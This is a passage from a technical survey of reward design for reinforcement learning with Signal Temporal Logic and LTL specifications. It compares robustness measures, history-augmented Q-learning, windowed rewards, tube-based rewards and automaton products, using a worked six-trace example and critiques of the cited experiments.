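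The opposite mistake is also possible. A policy that yields D in 90% of runs and A in 10% has a mean of −0.05. A policy that always yields B ranks higher, with a mean of −0.02, even though it never satisfies the specification.

A designer who knows the highest possible score can use the mean to find a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. No trace can score above 0.05 under the step-response formula, because the settling margin cannot be larger, so a mean of 0.035 requires at least 70% of runs to be correct. This bound can be very loose. For the policy that always yields E, the bound is only 20%, even though every run is correct.

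*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats two goals as separate problems. One is to maximise the probability that a run meets its requirement with a chosen tolerance for delay, and the other is to maximise expected robustness.

### Smoothing the minimum

Many optimisation methods follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the score fastest. The gradient of a minimum depends only on the lowest term and jumps when another term becomes the lowest. A common replacement is the log-sum-exp function, a soft minimum with a sharpness $k$ that the designer chooses:

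$$\operatorname{softmin}_k(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\frac{1}{k}\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k x_i}$$

The sum contains $n$ terms, and the largest of them belongs to the smallest $x_i$. The sum is therefore at least as large as that one term and at most $n$ times as large, which gives the error bound

$$\min_i x_i - \frac{\log n}{k}\ \le\ \operatorname{softmin}_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \le\ \min_i x_i$$

The error is largest when all the terms are equal, as they are for D once it has settled, because each of its seven settling samples has a margin of 0.05. The smoothed margin is $0.05 - \log(7)/k$, which is about −0.145 at $k=10$ and 0.031 at $k=100$. The negative value at $k=10$ indicates a violation even though all seven samples are perfect.

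The whole formula also includes eleven overshoot margins, which push the smoothed scores down a little further:

| Trace | Correct? | Exact robustness | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | −0.95 | −1.145 | −0.969 |
| B | No | −0.02 | −0.234 | −0.039 |
| C | No | −0.10 | −0.233 | −0.100 |
| D | Yes | 0.05 | −0.196 | 0.030 |
| E | Yes | 0.01 | −0.226 | −0.009 |
| F | Yes | 0.05 | −0.192 | 0.030 |

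The correct traces still rank above the incorrect ones in this example, but at $k=10$ the gap between the worst correct trace and the best incorrect one shrinks from 0.03 to 0.007. The sign is also no longer reliable, since E still has a negative score at $k=100$ and $k$ would have to exceed about 195 to make it positive.

The error also grows with the sampling rate. If the sensor recorded D a hundred times a second, the settling period would contain 601 samples, and the smoothed settling margin at $k=100$ would drop from 0.031 to −0.014. The output would be the same, but the score would indicate a violation. A designer who samples faster therefore has to raise $k$ as well, but at a high $k$ almost all of the gradient comes from the lowest term, which is the problem that smoothing was meant to solve.

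For "and" and "always", log-sum-exp at least errs on the safe side, since a positive smoothed score proves that the true minimum is positive. The corresponding formula for a maximum errs in the other direction. If a condition must eventually hold and all seven samples miss it by 0.01, the smoothed score at $k=100$ is about +0.009, although the trace violates the requirement. Uzun and colleagues describe an earlier fix that replaces the smooth maximum with a weighted average:

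$$\frac{x_1 e^{k x_1} + \dots + x_n e^{k x_n}}{e^{k x_1} + \dots + e^{k x_n}}$$

This average never exceeds the true maximum, so a positive score is again trustworthy.

The tokamak controllers' SmoothMax is the same kind of average, but with a negative exponent, so it approximates a minimum. It would return exactly 0.05 for D's seven equal margins. However, an average is never lower than the true minimum, so it may hide a violation. With an exponent of −10, C's eleven overshoot margins average to about +0.01, even though C exceeds the limit.

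### Averaging within a run

Another way to reduce masking is to let every moment contribute to the score. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) introduced an average-based robustness for predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the plant. If the formula contains no "or", planning becomes a convex quadratic program, which computers solve efficiently. But a plain average loses the sign guarantee, since good moments can outweigh bad ones. C's overshoot margins, for example, average 0.17. Uzun and colleagues note that the 2016 method needs extra constraints to ensure that the planned trace satisfies the formula.

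The arithmetic-geometric mean keeps the sign guarantee by treating satisfied and violated formulas differently. For $n$ scores that must all be positive, it gives

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\rho_i, 0) & \text{if some } \rho_i \le 0 \\[2ex] \sqrt[n]{(1+\rho_1)\cdots(1+\rho_n)} - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Varnai and Dimarogonas print a maximum in the first line, but the sign guarantee they attribute to the measure requires a minimum. A maximum would give a violated formula a score of zero or more. If any score is negative, only the negative scores count, so positive scores cannot cancel a violation. If all the scores are positive, each one contributes. A set of five 1s therefore ranks below a set of one 1 and four 10s, whereas the ordinary minimum is 1 for both.

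The disadvantage is that the score jumps where the two cases meet. If E's oscillation grew until it almost touched the edge of its band, E's score would still be about 0.11, but it would drop to zero once the oscillation touched the edge. Uzun and colleagues add that the measure covers only some STL formulas.

### What a robustness measure can and cannot combine

Varnai and Dimarogonas asked which properties a measure should have if a learner is to use it. They concentrated on the rule for "and", because the rules for "or", "always" and "eventually" follow from it. They listed six properties:

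| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The score is zero or positive exactly when the trace satisfies the formula |
| Idempotence and commutativity | Combining equal scores returns the same score, and the order does not matter |
| Weak smoothness | The result never jumps, and its gradient jumps only where two terms tie for the lowest |
| Shadow-lifting | If all scores are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the result |
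| Boundedness | The result lies between the lowest and the highest score |
| Scale invariance | Doubling every score doubles the result |

The ordinary minimum lacks shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas say it also lacks weak smoothness, but it meets their definition as written because its gradient is constant wherever one term is strictly the lowest. The arithmetic-geometric mean has shadow-lifting but lacks weak smoothness and scale invariance.

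They then proved that no rule for "and" can be sound, idempotent and completely smooth. If one score, $b$, stays positive while the other, $a$, passes through zero, the verdict changes, so the combined score must be zero when $a = 0$. This holds for every positive $b$, so raising only $b$ when both scores are zero leaves the combined score at zero. By symmetry, so does raising only $a$. A smooth function with zero slope in each of these directions also has zero slope when both scores rise together. But idempotence requires a slope of 1 there, because two equal scores must combine to the same value, as when two scores of 0.01 give 0.01.

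A second result is that any measure with all six properties sometimes falls when one requirement improves and the rest stay the same. If two scores start at −1 and only one rises, shadow-lifting makes the combined score rise at first, but the other properties force it back towards −1 as the rising score grows without limit.

Varnai and Dimarogonas constructed a measure with all six properties. If $m$ is the lowest score, $d_i = (\rho_i - m)/|m|$ is the distance of each score above it, relative to the size of $m$. The measure is a weighted average in which a score counts for less the further it lies above the lowest:

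$$\frac{w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n}{w_1 + \dots + w_n}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\nu d_i}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} \rho_i & \text{if } m > 0 \\ m\,e^{-d_i} & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

The result is zero if the lowest score is zero. A larger $\nu$ brings the measure closer to the ordinary minimum. With $\nu = 3$ and one score fixed at −1, raising the other from −1 to −0.6 lifts the result from −1 to −0.92. Raising it further, to 1, lowers the result to almost −1.

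The comparison of the three measures used a simulated robot that had to visit two nearby circles repeatedly, reaching each within every four-second window. A reinforcement-learning method was run 25 times with each measure, using different amounts of guidance from a feedback controller. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
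|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New measure, $\nu = 3$ | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In the successful runs, the new measure reached a satisfactory solution 20–25% faster than the minimum. But without guidance, it succeeded in only 15 runs, against 21 for the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because it rewards large improvements in one requirement too much and the learning method handles jumps poorly. These results come from one small task, so they don't show which measure is better in general.

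### The generalised-mean measure

Uzun and colleagues' measure is smooth and always has the correct sign, so by Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof it cannot be exactly idempotent. In its simplest setting, the rule for "and" is

$$\begin{cases} \left(\epsilon^n + \displaystyle\prod_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\right)^{1/(2n)} - \sqrt{\epsilon} & \text{if every } \rho_i \ge 0 \\[2ex] \sqrt{\epsilon} - \left(\epsilon + \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\rho_i,0)^2\right)^{1/2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

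Apart from the small constant $\epsilon$, a satisfied formula receives the geometric mean of its scores. A violated one receives minus the root-mean-square of the violations, with satisfied parts counting as zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the value in the paper's examples, seven scores of 0.05 combine to 0.0499, so the measure is nearly idempotent at that size. The difference matters only very close to zero, where the measure becomes almost flat. The smoothness also depends on the predicates. The settling predicate $0.05 - |1-y| \ge 0$ has a kink at $y=1$, so a designer would have to split it into an upper and a lower limit.

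In their first test, masking kept an optimiser from satisfying the requirement. A simulated vehicle travels from $(0,0)$ to $(8,0)$ through nine points, moving at most 1.5 units between consecutive points, and at least one point must fall inside a circle off the initial path. The second point on that path is the closest to the circle. With the earlier smoothed measure at $k=25$, the optimiser adjusted almost only that point, but the vehicle cannot reach the circle from its start in one step. With the generalised-mean measure, the optimiser also adjusted the other points, and one of them ended up in the circle. The optimiser had a model of the vehicle and planned a single path, which is easier than learning a policy from experience.

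Applying the measures to the six traces, first over time and then to the two parts of the formula, gives these scores:

| Trace | Correct? | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | New measure, $\nu = 3$ | Generalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | −0.950 | −0.475 | −0.949 | −0.672 |
| B | No | −0.020 | −0.010 | −0.020 | −0.014 |
| C | No | −0.100 | −0.005 | −0.097 | −0.021 |
| D | Yes | 0.050 | 0.137 | 0.052 | 0.091 |
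| E | Yes | 0.010 | 0.113 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| F | Yes | 0.050 | 0.209 | 0.052 | 0.109 |

All four measures have the correct sign for every trace. But the arithmetic-geometric mean and the generalised mean break the tie between D and F in favour of F, the trace that does nothing for three seconds. While F's output stays at 0, it is 1.1 below the overshoot limit, and an average counts this as a large safety margin, which few designers would want to reward. Averages also reintroduce trade-offs between requirements, since more room below the overshoot limit can make up for less accurate settling, though only among traces that satisfy the formula.

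### Time robustness

The measures so far assess how far the output could move up or down before the verdict changes, but not how much earlier or later it could shift. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with three signals that must become positive at some point in a time window. One stays positive for most of the window, another has a brief spike, and the last becomes positive just before the deadline. All three have the same robustness because their peaks are equal.

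Donzé and Maler therefore define time robustness. For a predicate at a given moment, the backward version is how long the predicate has already had its current truth value, with a minus sign if it is false. The forward version is how long it will keep that value. Predicates are combined using the same minimum and maximum as before. If the backward version for a whole formula is $s$ seconds, delaying the events in the trace by less than $s$ does not change the verdict.

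This separates D from F. D enters its settling band at $t=3$, one second before the deadline, so its backward time robustness is 1 second. F enters the band exactly at the deadline and scores 0, because any delay would make it miss the deadline. But E also enters the band at $t=3$ and receives the same score as D, although its oscillation leaves a margin of only 0.01. Time robustness uses only whether each predicate is true or false, so it ignores the size of the margin. It also jumps whenever a predicate changes truth value, which makes it awkward for gradient-based methods.

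A designer can combine both kinds of margin. Donzé and Maler calculate the time robustness when every predicate must hold by a chosen margin. D has 1 second of time robustness if the required margin is zero, but no time to spare if it is 0.05, because its output reaches the reference only at $t=4$. Wang, Li and colleagues instead choose the longest delay the system should tolerate and take the lowest ordinary robustness over all delays up to that length. With a tolerated delay of one second, D scores 0 and F scores −0.95.

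## Making robustness a reward that a learner can use

Robustness is a score for a finished trace, but most reinforcement learners receive a reward after every command and maximise the sum. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes two obstacles this mismatch creates.

The right command can depend on more than the plant's present state. If a robot at position 2 has to pass position 3 before a deadline, it must go straight there when one step is left, but with plenty of time it could do something else first, so the learner needs a clock. A formula with nested operators also requires a record of the past. The condenser in Song and colleagues' benchmark must enter its pressure band between seconds 30 and 35 and stay there for four seconds. If the pressure is inside the band at second 36, the requirement can still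 be met if the pressure entered at second 34, but not if it entered at second 35.5. A learner that observes only the present pressure and the time cannot distinguish these cases, so a reward for meeting the requirement would break the Markov condition.

The other obstacle is that robustness is a minimum or maximum over the run rather than a sum. If the learner gets a single score at the end, it cannot determine which of several hundred commands produced that score.

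For a formula without nested operators, the designer can easily remove the first obstacle. In the six-trace example, let the margin $m_t$ be the overshoot margin $1.1 - y_t$ before $t=4$, and from then on the smaller of the overshoot margin and the settling margin $0.05 - |1-y_t|$. The robustness of the trace is the lowest $m_t$. The designer can add a clock and the lowest margin so far to the state, and set each reward to the change in that lowest margin. Trace D receives 1.1 at $t=0$, then −0.5, −0.3, −0.15 and −0.1, and nothing afterwards. These rewards add up to 0.05, which is the robustness of D.

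But these rewards give poor guidance. A, which never moves, has collected 1.1 points by $t=3$, while D has only 0.15. A loses 2.05 points at $t=4$, when the settling requirement begins. After that, its controller gains no reward by correcting the output, because the lowest margin can never rise.

### One score at the end of the run

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used policy search, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly and needs only a single score for each run. At step $t$, their policy draws a command at random from a normal distribution centred on $K_t s_t + k_t$, where $s_t$ is the state, $K_t$ is a fixed gain and $k_t$ is an offset that the algorithm learns. Each time step has its own offset, so the policy can respond differently to the same state at different times.

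In each round, the algorithm tries the current policy several times with random variations and computes the robustness $R_i$ of each run. It then gives every run a weight

$$w_i \propto e^{R_i/\eta}$$

and replaces each offset with the weighted average of the offsets from those runs. The number $\eta$ comes from a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. Runs with high robustness count more, but every command in a good run gets the same credit, whether it helped or not.

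Li and colleagues wrote their requirements in truncated linear temporal logic, a relative of STL in which time limits are optional. They argue that a robot may be able to do a task, but not by a deadline the designer had to guess. Its robustness rules use the same minimum and maximum operations as STL's.

Their first experiments used a simulated arm with three joints. In one task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-made rewards. One gave fixed points, such as 5 for being at the goal and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of the distances to the goals and obstacles, with weights chosen by grid search. They also tried a version of the algorithm that uses step-by-step feedback, which only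 the hand-made rewards can provide.

Li and colleagues scored all the policies by average robustness, so only the learner with the robustness reward had trained on the measure used to compare them. They did not report how often the simulated arm satisfied its formula. On the single-goal task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness reward, which suggests the distance reward was a fair baseline. On the three-goal task, the robustness reward did much better, and the reward with fixed points failed to produce a useful policy. Part of this lead may come from the formula, which forbids the arm from returning to a goal and, as written, from spending two consecutive time steps inside one. Neither hand-made reward contains such a strict rule.

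The method needed a lot of data. The single-goal task took 200 rounds and the three-goal task took 500. The paper gives both 20 and 30 as the number of runs per round, so the tasks took at least 4,000 and 10,000 runs respectively.

Li and colleagues also trained a real robot, a Baxter with a seven-jointed arm, to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, and keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. They removed the toaster during training and penalised the arm for entering the space where the toaster would stand. Training took 80 rounds of 10 runs, with each run lasting about six seconds, or roughly 80 minutes of movement in total.

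They then tested each policy in ten trials. The policy trained on robustness succeeded every time, while the one trained on a hand-made reward never learned when to open the gripper. This is the paper's most direct evidence because it is a count of successes on a physical machine. However, ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

The baseline was also weaker than in simulation. Li and colleagues tuned its weights by hand because a thorough search on the robot would have taken too long. The reward favoured being close to the slot and far from the toaster, but these terms conflict near the goal because the slot is part of the toaster. The reward also favoured a closed gripper until the arm came within 3 cm of the slot's centre, so if a policy stopped 4 cm away, the reward would not have favoured releasing the bread.

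A later method, from Li, Ma and Belta's *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017), replaces part of this trial and error with gradients. It adjusts each recorded trace slightly to raise its smoothed robustness, then moves the policy towards the runs that most resemble the improved traces. The adjustment ignores the plant's dynamics, so each new trace has to stay close to one that the plant produced.

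They tested this method on a simulated car, with 40 runs in each of 50 rounds. They compared it with the earlier policy search, which used exact robustness as its reward, but not with a hand-made reward. The two methods did about equally well when the car had to reach one goal, and the new one did clearly better when the car had to visit three goals in order. Again, the only score was average robustness.

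It is unclear how much of the improvement came from smoothing. The formula for the single-goal task requires the car to be at the goal at some time step, but the smoothed version in the paper takes a soft minimum over all time steps, which requires it to be there at every step. The car starts elsewhere, so it could never satisfy that version. If the experiment used the smoothed version as printed, the car had an incentive to approach the goal at every step, which may have sped up learning more than the smoothing did.

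### Adding recent history to the state

Aksaray and colleagues kept the step-by-step reward and changed the state. They used Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for every pair of state and command and updates one estimate after each step. Q-learning requires a reward that depends only on the state.

Their method covers formulas of the form "always $\varphi$" or "eventually $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ looks only a limited time ahead. This limit is the horizon of $\varphi$. For "visit region A and region B within every three minutes", the horizon is three minutes. With a time step of $\Delta t$, the learner can judge $\varphi$ from the last $\tau$ samples, where

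$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\text{horizon of } \varphi}{\Delta t} \right\rceil + 1$$

The extended state therefore consists of the last $\tau$ samples. If the plant has $m$ states, there are up to $m^\tau$ such histories. In one experiment, a robot moved on a grid of 16 cells and $\tau$ was 3, which allows 4,096 combinations. Because the robot could only move to neighbouring cells, only 676 of these were possible. For a controller that distinguishes 100 output levels, samples 100 times a second and has a horizon of one second, the upper limit is $100^{101}$, far more than any table can hold.

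To turn the minimum or maximum into a sum, they used the terms inside the log-sum-exp function. If $\rho_t$ is the robustness of $\varphi$ on the last $\tau$ samples, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -e^{-\beta \rho_t} & \text{for "always } \varphi\text{"} \\ e^{\beta \rho_t} & \text{for "eventually } \varphi\text{"} \end{cases}$$

With a large $\beta$, the worst moment dominates the sum for "always" and the best moment dominates it for "eventually". But a large $\beta$ produces extreme rewards. At $\beta = 50$, the value used in their experiments, a sample of D after it has settled earns about −0.08, while a sample of A after $t=4$ earns about $-4 \times 10^{20}$. They note that larger values of $\beta$ slow learning.

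In an earlier paper from the same group, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Jones, Aksaray and colleagues changed the learning rule instead. They also stored recent history in the state, but updated the estimates only after each run ended, working backwards through it. For an "eventually" formula, the new estimate moves towards the larger of the present robustness and the estimate for the next state. This avoids the exponentials, and they proved that the estimates converge.

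However, the estimates do not always converge to the expected robustness. Suppose the best score so far is 0, and the rest of the run will score 1 or −1 with equal chance. The maximum will then be 1 or 0, so its expected value is 0.5. If the learner has already averaged the two future outcomes to 0, it takes the maximum of 0 and 0 and estimates 0. Adding the best score so far to the state would fix this, but would make the table even larger.

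Both papers compared robustness with a reward that depends only on whether the recent history satisfies $\varphi$. All the experiments simulated a robot moving on a grid with some randomness, and neither paper included a hand-made reward. The table gives the satisfaction rates, measured over 500 or 1,000 test runs per policy, with the mean robustness in brackets.

| Experiment | Trained on satisfaction | Trained on robustness |
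|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: reach a region, then stay away from it | 100% (0.229) | 100% (0.262) |
| Jones and colleagues: keep returning to two regions | 0% (−0.643) | 100% (0.105) |
| Aksaray and colleagues: reach a region within 7 steps | 99.9% (0.523) | 100% (1.497) |
| Aksaray and colleagues: keep returning to two regions | 73.2% (0.084) | 93.6% (0.422) |

The robustness reward made little difference to the satisfaction rate when the task was easy, but it helped a great deal when the robot had to keep returning to two regions, which few policies manage by chance. Jones and colleagues explain that robustness gives partial credit. A robot that almost keeps up the required rhythm scores better than one that wanders around, which guides the learner towards success. With the satisfaction reward, both score the same, so the learner has no guidance until it succeeds by chance. The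 researchers point out that with unlimited training, maximising satisfaction directly should achieve at least as high a satisfaction rate. The advantage in the table therefore applies to learning with limited data, here 1,200 and 2,000 training runs for the harder tasks.

Aksaray and colleagues also claim that a policy trained on the exponential rewards comes close to the highest possible expected robustness. In their harder task, the shortfall should be at most about 0.05. But their proof assumes that maximising the expected sum is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the sum. This is true if a policy always produces the same trace, but not if its traces vary by chance.

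The exponential reward affects the two kinds of formula differently. For "always", it makes the learner cautious. Mean robustness ranked a policy that yields D in 90% of runs and C in 10% above one that always yields E. With the exponential reward at $\beta=50$, the first policy's expected return is −15.4 and the second's is −4.2, so the reliable policy now ranks first, as most designers would prefer.

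For "eventually", the exponential favours risky policies over reliable ones. Suppose one policy always reaches its target with a margin of 0.05, while another reaches it with a margin of 0.2 in one run out of ten and otherwise misses by 0.1. Counting only the best moment of each run, the reliable policy averages about 12 points and the risky one about 2,200. This effect did no visible harm in the grid experiment, where a policy could reach the deepest part of the target region almost every time.

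### Replacing the history with flags

Much of the stored history is unnecessary. To judge whether a robot has visited region A within the last five steps, the learner needs only the time since the last visit. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) therefore replaces the history with one counter, called a flag, for each part of the formula. The flag for an "eventually" part jumps to 1 when its condition holds, then counts down to 0 over the length of the window. The flag for an "always" part counts up while its condition holds and drops to 0 when it fails.

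Each flag has at most $\tau$ values, and the number of states is the product of $m$ and the number of values of each flag. For the controller with 100 output levels and a one-second horizon, a single flag gives 10,100 states instead of $100^{101}$. Each further part of the formula still multiplies the number of states.

Venkataraman and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two regions on a grid of 36 cells. They varied the length of the window and trained for 10,000 runs for each length.

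| Window $\tau$ | States with flags | Training with flags | Training with full history | Satisfaction rate with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 324 | 6 min | 21 min | 67.9% |
| 5 | 900 | 18 min | 290 min | 82.4% |
| 6 | 1,296 | 24 min | Out of memory | 84.3% |

The satisfaction rates come from 500 test runs per policy. They rise with $\tau$ because a longer window gives the robot more time to get from one region to the other. The comparison is with the older state representation, not a hand-made reward.

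But the flags record only whether and when a condition held, so Venkataraman and colleagues used the satisfaction reward and left robustness to future work. Extending the flags to robustness would take more than storing the best margin and its age. Suppose the formula depends on the best of the last three margins, which were 0.3, 0.1 and then 0.2. The best is now 0.3, but it drops out of the window at the next step. A learner that had stored only the 0.3 and its age would have no record of the next best margin, 0.2.

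Their reward also doesn't quite match the satisfaction rate. For an "always" formula with $\beta = 50$, a window that violates $\varphi$ loses 1 point, and a window that satisfies it loses almost nothing. The learner therefore minimises the average number of violated windows. A policy that violates one window in half of its runs loses 0.5 points on average, and one that violates three windows in a fifth of its runs loses 0.6. The first policy gets a higher reward, even though its satisfaction rate is 50% and the second's is 80%.

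### Scoring short stretches of a trace

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object to both earlier approaches because storing the history makes the state space grow exponentially, and a single score at the end affects every state in the run equally. They leave the state unchanged and score short stretches of the trace. The learner collects a window of samples (15, for example) before it receives any rewards. Each sample's reward is then the robustness of the inner formula $\varphi$, computed from that sample to the end of the window.

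This gives frequent feedback and works with any learning algorithm. It also allows formulas without a time limit, because the computation stops at the end of the window. However, the reward is still not Markov, because it depends on what the plant does later in the window, and the same sample leaves less time to satisfy an "eventually" requirement near the end of the window than near the beginning.

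Summing such scores can also rank traces differently than whole-trace robustness does. In the six-trace example, the condition inside "always" depends on only one sample at a time, so each sample's score is its margin $m_t$. The last row adds a late version of F, which stays at 0 until $t=4$ and reaches the reference at $t=5$.

| Trace | Correct? | Robustness of whole trace | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
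| A | No | −0.95 | −2.25 |
| B | No | −0.02 | 1.47 |
| C | No | −0.10 | 1.55 |
| D | Yes | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| E | Yes | 0.01 | 2.22 |
| F | Yes | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| F, one second late | No | −0.95 | 3.75 |

The late version of F violates the specification as badly as A does, but its sum is higher than those of D and E. While its output stays at 0, it earns 1.1 points per sample for being far below the overshoot limit, which more than offsets the 0.95 points it loses at $t=4$. It would still rank above D if it were two seconds late. If the plant allowed the late trace but not F, a perfect learner would choose the late trace over D, so this would be a residual failure. The sign of the robustness no longer guarantees anything once the learner adds up scores from different moments.

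The designer can avoid this by counting only negative scores. All three correct traces then earn 0 and every incorrect one earns less, but the reward no longer distinguishes a safe margin from a narrow one. The exponential rewards would also put the late trace below D, but their range is enormous.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tested their method on a simulated cart-pole, the pole-balancing task described earlier. The usual reward gives 1 point per step while the pole stays within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Policies trained on it often let the cart drift slowly, because a run ends after a fixed number of steps, before the cart reaches the edge. Their formula required the pole to stay within 2° of upright, and the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre and keep slowing down almost to a stop.

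They scored the policies by how long the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 500 steps, and by the reward per run. The policy trained on the formula balanced the pole for longer from early in training. Balancing time is a fair measure because it is close to what the usual reward counts, but it does not show whether the cart stopped drifting or how often runs satisfied the formula.

The baseline was weak because it gave the same reward anywhere inside wide limits. Like an overshoot penalty, it did not distinguish between better and worse states within those limits. The formula also set much tighter limits. A hand-made reward for keeping the pole close to upright and the cart close to the centre might have done just as well, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the logic from the benefit of more detailed feedback.

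### Turning the formula into a tube

Another way to avoid storing history is to deal with the formula before training begins. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, convert it into a tube, which is a permitted region of the state space for every time step. The designer has to choose the regions so that every trace that stays inside them satisfies the formula. The reward then depends only on the present state and the time. For a round tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, it is

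$$k\,\big(r(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t) \rVert\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $k$ is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest at the centre. The learner receives the time as an additional input, which makes the reward Markov without any record of the past.

Jagabathula and colleagues claim that this method covers all of STL, whereas the Q-learning methods cover only certain forms of nesting. But most of the difficulty is now in building the tube, for which they refer to existing techniques. If a formula requires a robot to reach region A or region B at some point within a minute, a tube has to lead to one of them at a particular time. The learner cannot discover that the other region would have been easier to reach. A trace outside the tube may therefore satisfy the formula and still lose reward.

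The proof that a trace inside the tube satisfies the formula follows directly from the method's definition of a tube. It does not show that the trained policy stays inside. The method is meant for plants with unknown dynamics and limited actuators, and such a plant may be unable to follow a given tube.

The learner also adds up the rewards over time, so a large margin at one moment can again make up for a violation at another. For the six-trace specification, a tube could run from −0.1 to 1.1 until $t=3$ and from 0.95 to 1.05 afterwards, so its centre would jump from 0.5 to 1. If the output can follow the centre, the trace with the highest return is correct.

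Now suppose the output can reach 0.5 within the first second but can then rise by at most 0.2 per second. With $k=1$, a trace through 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 that then stays at 1 earns 1.95 points, although it is 0.15 below the tube at $t=4$. No trace that stays inside the tube earns more than 1.90, because it has to leave the centre earlier to arrive on time. The policy with the highest return therefore violates the specification, even though another policy satisfies it.

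For a box-shaped tube, the paper's reward adds up a separate term for each signal:

$$\sum_{i} k_i \min\big(x_t^i - \gamma_l^i(t),\ \gamma_u^i(t) - x_t^i\big)$$

Here $\gamma_l^i$ and $\gamma_u^i$ are the lower and upper limits for signal $i$. This sum can be positive even when the state is outside the tube. If one signal is 0.3 inside its limits, another is 0.1 outside, and both weights are 1, the reward is 0.2. Taking the minimum over the signals would make the sign correct at each moment, but then only the worst signal would affect the reward, as in ordinary robustness.

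## Rewards that count only satisfaction

A designer can also ignore the margin and reward a run only for meeting its specification. In the six-trace example, D, E and F would each earn 1 point at the end of the run, and A, B and C would earn nothing. The expected return then equals the probability of meeting the specification. A policy that yields D in 90% of runs and C in the rest averages 0.9, while one that always yields E averages 1, so the reliable policy ranks first, whereas mean robustness ranked it second.

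Like any pass-or-fail reward, this one gives a learner little guidance. Many requirements also have no final moment when the reward could be given. For example, no finite part of an endless run can show that the output eventually enters its band and stays there for good. Researchers handle such requirements by translating them into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows the run step by step, and attaching rewards to those states.

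### Linear temporal logic

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), an older and simpler relative of STL. Its formulas contain labels such as "in band", which are true or false at each time step, instead of inequalities between numbers. "Always" ($G$), "eventually" ($F$) and "until" ($U$) have no time intervals and cover the whole remaining run, and "next" ($X$) refers to the following step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three standard control exercises in LTL. A pole must always stay up ($G\,\textit{up}$), a car must eventually reach its goal ($F\,\textit{goal}$), and a pendulum must eventually stay up for good ($F\,G\,\textit{up}$). LTL is clumsy with deadlines, since even "$a$ holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms.

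"Reach the band, then stay in it" has the same form as the pendulum task, $F\,G\,\textit{in}$. If the six traces continued after $t=10$ as before, C, D, E and F would satisfy this formula, and A and B would violate it. The formula does not limit overshoot, so to exclude C the designer has to add $G\,\neg\textit{high}$, where "high" means that the output is above 1.1.

### The automaton and the product

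An automaton for $F\,G\,\textit{in}$ needs two working states, "waiting" and "committed". It starts in "waiting" and can stay there whatever the output does. At any step, the controller may switch it to "committed", where it stays as long as the output is in the band. If the output then leaves the band, the automaton enters a trap state and never gets out. "Committed" is an accepting state, and under the Büchi condition a run counts as correct if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often.

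Switching to "committed" is correct only if the output never leaves the band again. If the output does leave, the controller cannot undo the switch in that run, but it can learn to switch later in the next one. An automaton is limit-deterministic if all such choices come before a final part in which each label leads to exactly one next state. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) and *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) use this type instead of Rabin automata, which have a more complicated acceptance condition and are often larger. For one robot task in the 2019 paper, the limit-deterministic automaton has 5 states and the Rabin automaton has 11.

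The learner then works on the product of the plant and the automaton. Each state of the product pairs a plant state with an automaton state. Suppose the plant has only two states, "out" and "in". The command "push" switches it between them, and "hold" leaves it where it is.

| Plant | Automaton | Best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Waiting | Push | In, waiting |
| In | Waiting | Commit | In, committed |
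| In | Committed | Hold | In, committed |
| Out | Committed | None | Trap |

A reward that depends on the current pair of plant and automaton states is Markov, because the automaton's state records what matters about the past. Bansal, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that must visit a goal and then return to its start. At the same point on the path, the robot must move toward the goal if it hasn't visited it yet and toward the start if it has. The product requires no model of the plant, since a program can update the automaton after every real step.

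### Rewards for endless runs

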